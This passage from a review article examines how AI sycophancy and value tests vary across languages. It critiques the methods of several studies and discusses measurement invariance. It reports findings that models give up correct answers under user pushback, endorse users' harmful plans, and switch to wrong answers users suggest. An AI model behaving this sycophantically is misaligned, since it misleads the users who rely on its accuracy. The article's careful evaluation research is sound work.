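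Its framework for language models, PrismEval, splits the variation in scores into two parts. One is the overall effect of each prompt feature, such as the order of the options. The other is the extra change in the difficulty of particular tasks under particular prompts, which corresponds to DIF. The data came from *DOVE*, in which Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied details such as the punctuation between answer options and how the options were numbered or lettered.

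The prompt strongly affected the five models' scores, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks shifted unusually in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This is much more encouraging than the rates of DIF in the translated tests. The comparison is limited, though, because changing a question's format keeps most of its words while translation replaces them all, and the two studies used different methods to identify shifts.

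A tester could treat language as one more feature of the prompt. Suppose sycophancy rises by 12 points when the prompt is in Hindi with the respectful *aap*, but by only 4 points with the casual *tum*. The form of address then accounts for 8 of the 12 points. Analyzing the individual items could show whether the remaining 4 points are spread across the test or come from a few items. If the effect is spread evenly, this analysis could not show whether it comes from the model or from the translation, because either could raise the score on every item.

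The dissertation also develops a method for finding DIF across many groups of people, which could help with a test in 25 languages. The method uses the fact that an item with DIF in one group is more likely to have it in others, instead of treating every combination of item and group as unrelated. In simulations, it found small effects that a standard method missed.

### What to do with a flagged item

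The tester should first consider whether the flag is a false alarm. If 50 items have no DIF and the tester checks each at the 5% level, two or three will be flagged by chance on average. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report on American educational tests, concludes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be errors. It supports keeping items with slight to moderate DIF if content reviewers can't find a cause.

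If the reviewers do find a fault in the wording, the tester can repair the item but then has to test it again. In *Evaluating guidelines for test adaptations*, Sireci, Harter and Ehrlich (2006) checked the items of a translated survey for DIF after the first translation and again four years later, after a more rigorous one. Some items had improved but others had not.

An item can also show DIF when its translation is flawless, because responses may depend on something besides the tendency being tested. Suppose a sycophancy test includes ten false medical claims, and models know less about medicine in Hindi. They will accept more of these claims in Hindi than their total scores would predict, so a DIF analysis will flag those items. Rewording them won't help, but the tester could keep only the claims that a model recognises as false in both languages when no user is pressing it to agree.

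Dropping an item is simple, but it can change what the test covers. If all the items about business plans show DIF and the tester removes them, the remaining test may measure only deference on facts. The tester can instead keep the items under partial invariance, so that they still help distinguish more sycophantic models from less sycophantic ones within a language.

If the difference remains even though the wording is equivalent and the models have the relevant knowledge, it may be a real finding, so the tester should keep the item and report its result separately.

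DIF matters to the extent that it changes the score on the whole test. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, models with the same total score are 20 percentage points more likely to answer the item sycophantically in Hindi. In a 20-item test, one such item raises the average score by 1 point, and five raise it by 5. If two items shift up by 20 points and two shift down by the same amount, the average stays the same even though four items have DIF. Reporting the difference between the languages with and without the flagged items would show readers how much the result depends on them.

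## What sycophancy tests have found across languages

Researchers have compared sycophancy in as many as 38 languages, and their results conflict. In one study, models were most sycophantic in the languages in which they were least proficient. In another, a model was sycophantic six times as often in English as in Japanese. The main studies did not test for measurement invariance or differential item functioning, so we have to judge them by their items, translations and scoring.

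### Forced choices in 38 languages

The largest study is by Shah and colleagues, who scored pairs of fixed replies by the probability a model assigned to each. They wrote 150 prompts in English on each of 33 topics, from diets and pop culture to drug use and revenge, and translated them. Six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) made about 1.1 million forced choices. The study counts both agreeing that an all-meat diet is best and approving of a plan to evade taxes as sycophancy.

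The study sorts the languages into three tiers. The 19 high-resource languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, have a lot of training text, and the 14 low-resource languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, have less. The five "zero-shot" languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are almost absent from the examples developers use to train assistants.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
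|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model chose the validating reply more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers paid particular attention to some of the low-resource languages, chose it about equally often in the high-resource and low-resource languages.

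Shah and colleagues argue that their metric separates the model's preference from its ability to write, but the model still has to understand the prompt and both options. A model that understood no Lao would still score one reply higher than the other, and if nothing else favored either reply, it would look sycophantic 50% of the time. Llama's rate could therefore rise from 24% to 35% without any change in deference if it chose at random on about 43% of the zero-shot items (0.57 × 24.1% + 0.43 × 50% ≈ 35%).

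Random choice can't explain rates above 50%, and in Khmer and Lao several models chose the validating reply to safety-critical prompts more than 70% of the time. The models may have been more deferential in those languages, but in all three examples printed in the study, the validating reply also repeats more of the user's words. In one, a user on an all-meat diet asks whether plants are "mostly toxic". The validating reply mentions both the diet and toxic plants, while the other reply mentions fiber, vitamins and the scientific consensus. Language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared, and this may have a larger effect in a language where the model has few other cues for predicting the text.

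The gap between tiers was nearly the same for every kind of topic. For Mistral, it was 29 points on neutral topics, 30 on controversial ones and 29 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues see this as a failure of safety training to protect users where protection matters most. We would expect the same pattern if the model understood less, or if the scoring favored replies that repeat the prompt.

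The machine translation systems also differ between tiers. TowerInstruct produced nine of the high-resource versions and none in the other tiers, while NLLB produced 13 versions, all low-resource or zero-shot. Two volunteers per language reviewed the translations and gave the same rating 90% of the time, but this doesn't show how many translations they approved.

Bad translations can't be the whole explanation, because all six models received the same items. The versions in low-resource languages that raised Mistral's rate by 25 points left Gemma's almost unchanged. The models' familiarity with these languages must also matter, although the test can't show whether unfamiliarity makes a model more deferential or less able to tell the replies apart.

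Shah and colleagues also found that Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages whose words their tokenizers split into more pieces. They call this splitting a cause of the failure, but their evidence is a correlation that largely disappears in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Tokenizers tend to split rare languages more finely, so the number of pieces may just reflect how little text in a language the model was trained on. The number of pieces also affects the score directly, because calculating the score involves averaging over tokens. And the study counts words by the spaces between them, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, so their tokens per word can't be compared with those of the other languages.

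Repeating each prompt with the user's opinion reversed would show whether Mistral prefers the reply that calls plants toxic even when the user has just praised vegetables.

### Separating what a model knows from whether it defers

Pokharel and Agrawal tested knowledge and deference separately. They gave three models 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from GlobalMMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. The questions were the same in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The user then challenged each answer by declaring it incorrect, saying that most people disagree, expressing doubt, or making an emotional appeal to reconsider. The user never suggested another answer.

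Each trial falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the first answer was correct and whether the model then changed it.

| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | True sycophancy | Robust |
| First answer wrong | Uninformed deference | Honest uncertainty |

The main result is the share of correct first answers that the model gave up. This should keep poor knowledge of a language from looking like deference. The rates for TruthfulQA were:

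| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen's first answers were correct in 70% of trials in English, its best language, and 60% in Japanese, its worst. After the challenges, it kept a correct answer in only 25% of the English trials (70% × 0.36) but 54% of the Japanese ones (60% × 0.90). On GlobalMMLU, Qwen also gave up more of its correct answers in English (63%) than in Japanese (25%).

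Each question appears four times, once per challenge, so the trials aren't independent and the study's margins of error, about 5 points, are too narrow. Even if we count each question only once, the 54-point difference between English and Japanese has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The other models did not share this pattern. Averaged over the six languages, GPT-5.4 mini gave up 21% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and 23% on GlobalMMLU. Its rates in individual languages ranged from 14% to 30%, and on GlobalMMLU it gave way most in Japanese, the language in which Qwen gave way least. Its average also depends heavily on which challenges are used. When the user flatly said the answer was incorrect, GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and 48% on GlobalMMLU, compared with 13–18% for the other challenges.

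Across the six languages, higher accuracy went with more sycophancy for every model and question set, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.83. But six languages is a very small sample, and a more detailed analysis showed a clear association in only one of the six combinations of model and question set. Qwen was most deferential in its best language, but this doesn't seem to be a general rule.

The wording of the challenges may explain some of the differences. Claude Opus 4.7 translated them, and two native speakers helped check the translations. The Spanish user addresses the model with the familiar *tú*, while the French and Russian users address it formally. The emotional user says "It means a lot to me that you reconsider" in English, but something closer to "it would be a great help" in Japanese. Only a quarter of the trials used this appeal, so its wording could account for at most 25 points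 of Qwen's 54-point gap.

### What a change of answer can mean

The study counts any change of answer as giving way, even a change from wrong to right. In 40–45% of the trials it labels "uninformed deference", the model moved from a wrong answer to the correct one. A model that picked at random from the remaining options would do this a third of the time with four options and half the time with three. The challenges may therefore have made the models switch answers without helping them tell which was right. An overall rate that includes these trials exaggerates the harm, since some users ended up with a better answer.

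A model's correct first answer may be a guess. Llama answered about 50% of the GlobalMMLU questions correctly. A model that could reliably answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would get the same score (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2), and a third of its correct answers would be guesses. Giving up a guess when someone objects is reasonable. Asking each question several times before challenging the model would help identify the questions it can reliably answer.

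The study also doesn't describe a control in which the model answers the same question again without being challenged. If Qwen changed 8% of its Japanese answers without a challenge, the 10% it changed under pressure would show almost no deference.

When Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to reason in English for two or three sentences before giving a final answer, the average rate at which the models gave way on TruthfulQA fell from 35% to 9% for Qwen and from 21% to 3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Reasoning in the language of the prompt lowered the rates nearly as much. The original rates, measured without an instruction to reason, may therefore overstate how often the same models would give way when they reason first.

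### Agreeing with a friend's opinion

Questions of opinion, unlike factual questions, usually have no correct answer for the model to abandon. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism from tweets. In each prompt, the user says that a friend holds the opinion and asks for the model's stance. GPT-4o translated the prompts into five languages and classified the replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. Two people checked 50 English and 50 Arabic classifications and agreed with all of them, but nobody did this for the other four languages.

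The table shows how often each model agreed.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 8% | 3% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 43% | 11% | 43% | 2% | 35% |

The prompt language clearly affected the answers, but it is doubtful that the test measured sycophancy. The user attributes the opinion to a friend and never endorses it. The model may also agree because it holds the same view, so Claude's agreement that men and women should have equal rights, for example, is weak evidence of sycophancy.

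More agreement in one language can also mean that the model takes a position more often. In Arabic, Gemini agreed with 36% of the opinions, disagreed with 55%, and was neutral on 9%. GPT-4o mini never disagreed in Arabic, so its results look more like a general tendency not to contradict opinions.

The study introduces language-exclusive sycophancy, the share of opinions that a model agrees with in exactly one of the six languages. It was 10% for Claude, 31% for Gemini and 33% for GPT-4o mini. Most of the cases were in Arabic for Claude (28 of 35) and GPT-4o mini (74 of 118), while Chinese had the largest share of Gemini's (51 of 109).

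These percentages are hard to interpret because chance alone can produce high values. A model that agreed at random with 10% of opinions in every language would agree in exactly one of six languages 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 35% of the time. The concentration in Arabic is more informative, since random agreement would be spread evenly. But the Arabic cases mostly involve opinions against abortion and feminism, so the model may be expressing more conservative views in Arabic, which would be a difference in values rather than in sycophancy.

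Presenting both sides would help to separate these explanations. *ELEPHANT*, the benchmark that tests whether models protect the user's self-image, does this by describing a moral conflict from each person's point of view in turn. The 11 models it tested sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases. If GPT-4o mini, tested in Arabic, agreed both with a friend who believed abortion is wrong and with one who believed it is acceptable, we could call it agreeable.

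The translation may also have affected the results. In the one prompt that the study prints in all six languages, the Spanish version leaves out the question "What is your stance on this?" between the friend's opinion and the answer options. If other Spanish prompts also omit the question, that might help explain why Gemini agreed with 35% of opinions in Spanish but 2% in Portuguese, a closely related language.

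### Suggested answers, formal users and indirect corrections

*Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2026) used a stricter definition. The user suggests a wrong answer, either as a hesitant learner or as a confident expert. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it matches the suggestion and differs from the answer the model gave without the suggestion. Changes from a wrong answer to the right one, or to a third answer, don't count.

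The study covers eleven languages and three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. On general knowledge questions, the models followed the suggestion in 41–50% of cases in English and 54–59% in the multilingual version. On maths problems, the rates were 47–56% and 55–68%. Every model followed the suggestion more often in the multilingual version, by 6 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers selected questions on which a model had already followed a wrong suggestion, as Pucci and Ranaldi had done in *Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent*. The rates are therefore much higher than we should expect on ordinary questions, and the gap between languages may depend on which questions were selected. One table in the study is also hard to interpret. Llama agreed with the user in both English and Swahili 91% of the time but took the same action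 in the two languages only 15% of the time, even though agreeing in both would seem to count as the same action.

Ranaldi and Pucci then trained the models to choose between asking for clarification, going along with the user and correcting them. Training on English examples reduced the rates to 8–14% in English and 10–16% in the multilingual versions. Much of what the models learned therefore carried over to other languages. The gap between the English and multilingual versions shrank to 1–5 points, although gaps tend to shrink when all rates are low.

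A translator can unintentionally change how expert the user sounds, which may affect the result. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) varied the user's stated credentials separately from the formality of the language. Some open-weight models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to explicit expertise. The researchers also found significant differences between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese, so a score for Spanish may depend on which variant the translator uses.

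How directly a model disagrees can also vary by language. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether seven models corrected factual errors placed inside requests for information. Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, explicitly refuted the errors less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. When models pushed back in those three languages, they mostly did so indirectly. The paper connects this with the idea that speakers of these languages tend to communicate less directly than speakers of English or German. If Hindi speakers recognize such replies as corrections, a test that counts only explicit corrections will overstate sycophancy in Hindi.

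Pokharel and Agrawal also cite Manon Kempermann's preprint *Sycophancy without borders?*, on social sycophancy in several languages. By their account, it found that agreement under pressure varies with the language.

### Why the studies disagree

The results that seem most opposed come from different sets of languages. Pokharel and Agrawal's six languages all belong to Shah and colleagues' high-resource tier. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the same model could defer more in English than in Japanese, as Qwen did, but still defer most in Lao. Shah and colleagues' average for Qwen across the 19 high-resource languages is also consistent with large differences among them.

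The studies also count different behaviors.

| Study | What the user does | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | States an opinion or plan and asks for agreement | The validating reply is more probable per token |
| Pokharel and Agrawal | Challenges an answer without suggesting another | The model gives up a correct answer |
| Aldahlawi and colleagues | Reports a friend's opinion | The model agrees |
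| Ranaldi and Pucci | Suggests a wrong answer | The model switches to that answer |

Even in English, a model that shows one of these behaviors may not show the others. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranks it as the least. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for everything from abandoning a correct answer to softening criticism. Almost all of the 106 experts surveyed for the same paper considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors qualify. No study has given the same models all four of the tests in the table in several languages, so we don't know whether a language with high scores on one test would also have high scores on another.

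Whether a study accounts for what the model knows can also affect which languages look more sycophantic, as in the invented 200-claim test. Pokharel and Agrawal's totals imply that GPT-5.4 mini changed 21% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and 64% of its wrong ones, or 31% overall. If it answered only half the questions correctly in another language, the same two rates would mean it changed about 43% of its answers, and a study that counted every change would report 12 points more sycophancy in that language.

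Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Shah and colleagues suggest that models agree by default and that safety training, which is mostly in English, teaches them not to. If so, sycophancy should be lowest in English. Others think that models learn to please users from training on human approval. If that training is also mostly in English, sycophancy could be highest there. Shah and colleagues' results fit the first idea and Qwen's fit the second, but neither study tested the explanation. A direct test would compare the same model before and after its training as an assistant, in each language.

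Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. The models in the Shah and Ranaldi studies have at most 24 billion parameters, and the three in the study by Aldahlawi and colleagues date from 2024. GPT-5.4 mini and the Qwen 3.5 models in *Pushback in a Haystack* are from 2026, but none of these studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026. Stronger models are usually more capable in every language, so gaps caused by poor comprehension may shrink. Differences in how directly a model corrects people could last longer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though far more capable than the small open-weight models, still refuted errors less explicitly in Hindi than in English.

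## What value and political tests, and real conversations, have found across languages

Questions about politics, religion or family life have no correct answer, unlike many sycophancy items. A model therefore can't get them wrong for lack of knowledge, but it is also harder to notice when translation has slightly changed a question's meaning.

### One political questionnaire in several versions

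Levy Yeyati and colleagues have come closest to testing whether such a questionnaire is equivalent across languages. They repeated their comparison with different translations, different wordings and a second questionnaire to see which results persisted.

They mainly used the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times, with every statement in a separate conversation. The table shows the average economic and social positions.

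| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

The models fall in roughly the same political region in every language. All are left of center, and only GPT-3.5 in French falls outside the libertarian half. But the order of the models changes. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five have the opposite order in Spanish or French from the one they have in English, depending on the axis.

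Sometimes one model accounts for the reversals. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four occur because Mistral Large moves from the rightmost position to the leftmost, while the other four models keep their order. Other reversals involve near ties. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis, so almost any change could swap them.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked whether a few statements caused the differences, by recalculating each difference 10,000 times on random resamples of the questionnaire. Thirteen of the 30 differences between pairs of languages kept their direction in nearly all the resamples. An audit of the official Spanish translation flagged ten statements whose meaning had changed. These made up 16% of the questionnaire and contributed 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, so they moved the scores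 only slightly more than an average statement did.

The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new ones from DeepL, a machine translation system. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements were worded differently, but 12 of the 13 robust differences still remained, in the same direction. Across the five models, the Spanish–English differences on the economic axis correlated at 0.94 between the old and new translations. The correlation drops to about 0.79 without GPT-3.5, which had unusually large shifts.

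The models' rankings were less stable. Adding the new Spanish–English differences to the English positions gives each model's position under the machine translation. On the economic axis, three of the ten pairs of models, all involving GPT-4o, change order between the two Spanish versions, compared with four between English and the official Spanish. Changing the Spanish translation therefore reordered the models almost as much as changing the language did. Some of the reordering between the Spanish versions is chance, since one of the three pairs is nearly tied and the researchers ran the versions in separate sessions.

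Rewording had a larger effect on some results. The researchers paraphrased each version by using DeepL to translate it into German and back, so that they did not choose the words themselves. GPT-3.5 had been 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this gap disappeared with the paraphrases. Three models that had shown almost no economic difference between the two languages now appeared 1.0 to 1.9 points further left in Spanish.

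The English version seems to have caused much of this. Paraphrasing it in English moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. If a model's English score moves right and its Spanish score doesn't change, the model will look more left-wing in Spanish. Researchers who used only one English version could not detect this shift.

On a different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, scores still differed between languages, but the pattern changed again. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large were all further left economically in Spanish, while GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right. Only Mistral Large clearly moved left in Spanish on both tests. These results suggest that the models' political scores depend on the language, but they don't show that Spanish makes a given model more left-wing by a certain amount.

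The results also differ between versions of the same product. On the economic axis, testing in French moved GPT-3.5's score 4.8 points to the right, GPT-4o's 0.9 points to the left and GPT-5.2's 1.7 points to the left.

### Why other studies find larger or smaller differences

Two earlier studies used the same questionnaire in many more languages. In one, as described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and also told them to answer as citizens of different countries. A model's positions varied about two and a half times as much when the language changed as when the assigned nationality changed. The questionnaires were machine-translated, which could explain part of the variation across languages.

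*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) avoided this problem by using the official versions in 14 languages. It also found differences between languages, and larger models had significantly different positions in more pairs of languages.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found almost no differences in the political opinions that models expressed in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. They first tested 15 models for robustness to changes in wording and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests. The models' overall political positions did not differ significantly between English and the other languages. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more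 in German, Spanish and Italian.

The choice of European languages can't fully explain the disagreement, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found their differences in English, Spanish and French, which are all in this set. Screening out erratic models can't fully explain it either, because a version of GPT-3.5 passed the screening, and GPT-3.5 is the model that moved furthest on the Political Compass.

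The scoring probably matters more. Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement and averaged over many phrasings of each statement. Under this method, a model that answers "agree" in English and "strongly agree" in French gets the same score in both languages, but its positions on the Political Compass can differ. Averaging over phrasings also reduces the effect of wording, which changed the scores in the paraphrase experiment.

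Averaging over models can hide differences too. In the official Spanish version of the Political Compass, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the right and Mistral Large moved 1.7 to the left. The average economic shift of all five models was 0.05 points, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have found almost no effect of Spanish.

Weeber and colleagues also tested each model separately, and three of the six showed a significant difference on at least one policy issue. But they used a test designed for independent groups, even though the same statements appear in every language. As with the earlier paired comparisons of models, ignoring the pairing makes a small, consistent shift harder to detect. Some issues also had fewer than 20 statements, so finding no significant difference here doesn't establish that the languages were equivalent.

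Model size may also contribute. Helwe and colleagues found that smaller models were more stable across languages, and most of the models Weeber and colleagues tested were small. Stability isn't always good, because a model with no opinions can also be stable. If it picked its answers at random, it would get about the same total in every language.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), a later study on Helwe's set of languages, shows how the instructions can add to the effect. It asked for opinions of two or three sentences instead of a number, which is closer to how people use chatbots. However, its prompt begins by telling the model that it is an assistant who speaks the language in question, such as an "Afrikaans-speaking assistant". The study therefore changes a small part of the model's assigned identity along with the language, which might affect whose views the model expresses.

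### One polyglot or many monolinguals

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked whether a model resembles a multilingual person, who usually has one set of opinions across languages, or a crowd of monolingual speakers who each have their own. They used human-translated questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

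Before comparing languages, the researchers measured how much a model's answer depends on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Each question had five answers, which they put in all 120 possible orders. They labelled the answers with either letters or numbers and ended the prompt in three slightly different ways, such as with an extra space. This gives 120 × 2 × 3 = 720 versions of each question per language, or 5,760 across all eight languages.

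These versions provide a baseline for judging a difference between languages. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 430 of the 720 English versions and 400 of the 720 German ones. The gap between languages is 4 percentage points, while formatting alone changes the answer about four times in ten in either language. If the model instead agreed in 700 English versions and only 70 German ones, formatting could not explain the difference.

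Most of the more than 30 models failed at the first step, which was to answer consistently. Only seven gave their most common answer in over 40% of cases on average, when picking at random would give 20%. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59%, or 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer, as do "disagree" and "strongly disagree".

Consistency also varied widely between questions. Labat and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1.585 if it is evenly split between agreeing, disagreeing and being neutral. For Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was 0.11 on taxes for the environment and 0.19 on whether same-sex couples make good parents, but 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure. A questionnaire could therefore make the model appear to have firm views or none, depending on which questions it included.

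All seven models seemed to answer certain questions differently depending on the language, but their answers to other questions were consistent across languages. An average over the whole survey would hide this difference. The pattern resembles differential item functioning, and it could come from the models or from the wording of the questions whose answers varied.

One limitation is that the researchers took the letter or number to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of letting it write a reply. Other work has found that the two can differ for the same model.

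Weeber and colleagues tested whether models have separate political opinions in each language by training them in English and checking whether their opinions in other languages changed too. They used statements from English-language party manifestos to train two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer either left-wing or right-wing responses. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. The largest exception was that Llama's views on the welfare state differed significantly between languages after right-wing training.

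This is good evidence that small models, at least, use many of the same internal mechanisms to produce opinions in these languages. It doesn't contradict the language-specific answers to some survey questions, because training can shift a model's opinions in the same direction in every language without changing an existing gap between two of them. The five languages all have a great deal of training text, so we can't assume the same would happen in Telugu or Lao.

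### When the language changes who is answering

Many of these questions, such as "How important is leisure time in your life?", make sense only for a person. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from two international surveys to ten models in 11 languages, and found that models switched between answering as a person and answering as an AI. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time 1 (very important) and sometimes 4 (not at all important), and its explanation for the 4 was that an AI doesn't need leisure.

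This alone can create a difference between languages. Suppose a model answers 1 whenever it speaks as a person and 4 whenever it speaks as an AI. If it speaks as an AI 10% of the time in English, its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If it does so 40% of the time in Hindi, its average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. Leisure would seem much less important in Hindi, even though the model's answer in each role is the same in both languages.

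Refusals also varied by language. When the prompt asked for a human's perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91% of the English prompts but only 36% of the Farsi ones. GPT-3.5 answered every such prompt in Hindi and 38% in Russian. On average, the ten models gave usable answers slightly less often when the prompt named no perspective (90%) than when it did (93%). For this reason, and because models switched between answering as a person and as an AI, *LLMs and Cultural Values* limits its main analysis to prompts that tell the model to answer as a human or as a person of a particular nationality.

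With these prompts, changing the language moved the answers about as much as keeping the prompt in English and changing the nationality. Helwe and colleagues found a larger effect of language relative to nationality on the Political Compass, so how the two effects compare may also depend on the questionnaire.

The models' answers in a language only weakly resembled those of its speakers. The resemblance should have been stronger if the models had learned the speakers' values from their texts. Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than writing the prompt in the country's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

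On individual questions, the variation in models' answers between languages only loosely matches the variation in people's answers between countries. The study measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, this was 0.59 for people in the 11 countries but only 0.10 for models answering as a human in the 11 languages. On the importance of knowing about science in daily life, it was 0.22 for people and 0.42 for models.

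Even official translations can contribute to such differences. In English, one item is whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal marital relationship. A person who disapproves of affairs but not of a single brief romance could answer the three versions differently without changing their opinion.

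Comparing a language with a country's population raises a further problem, since few languages belong to a single country. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which concerns moral dilemmas about whose life to save, lists Arabic as a main language of countries from Algeria to Bahrain, and three main languages for Belgium. It tentatively suggests scoring a country by averaging the results for its languages, weighted by their numbers of first-language speakers. This gives Belgium a score, but still assumes that a model's answers in French represent both Belgians and Cameroonians.

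To reduce refusals, *AIPsychoBench* told six models to play a person taking a psychological test, which raised the share of usable answers from 70% to 90%. The benchmark has 777 questions in 112 subcategories, machine-translated into seven languages. In 43 subcategories, the score in at least one language differed from the English score by at least 5% of the maximum. The largest difference, 20.2%, was on a scale of how far people's self-worth depends on God's love, where models scored higher in Arabic than in English.

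That result could mean that models are more religious in Arabic, but it could also come from the prompt, which asks the model to imagine a test taker without saying who it is. A model may reasonably predict that someone taking a test in Arabic is more likely to be devout, and so give more religious answers even if its own tendencies are the same in every language.

The smaller differences are also hard to tell apart from side effects of the method. Adding the role-play instruction changed the score by 4% or more in 26 of the 112 subcategories, even when the language stayed the same. Seven comparisons in each subcategory make 784 in total, and some of these would probably show a difference of more than 5% by chance.

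### Claude's values in 20 languages

Questionnaires contain questions that users seldom ask, and the answers are a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* instead examined what the company's chatbot, Claude, had told users in 309,815 conversations. In each one, the user had asked for something without a single right answer, such as advice about a new job. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.

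The researchers started with the 3,307 values, such as helpfulness and transparency, that *Values in the Wild* (2025) had found in Claude's earlier conversations. They grouped these by hand into 339 broader values. Claude then read each conversation and marked each of the 339 as present or absent in Claude's replies.

Because 339 separate comparisons in 20 languages are too many to interpret, the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. Encouraging replies, for example, were often warm and positive too, and less often rigorous. The researchers found four axes, each running between two groups of values. The table shows the languages that leaned furthest in each direction.

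| Axis | Furthest toward the first | Furthest toward the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. Claude showed warmth in Hindi and Arabic through polite language, humor and approval of the user's ideas. Its rigor in English and Russian consisted of challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Execution means concentrating on getting results rather than on what Claude is unsure of.

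Anthropic points out that a user with a weak business plan might therefore come away more hopeful after discussing it in Hindi than in Russian. This is close to what sycophancy tests try to measure, and a similar pattern appeared in the study of opinions, where an older Claude model agreed with a friend's view far more often in Arabic than in English. But approving of a user's ideas isn't sycophantic if the ideas are good. The axis most concerned with deference was also one of the two on which languages differed least.

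### What the controls remove

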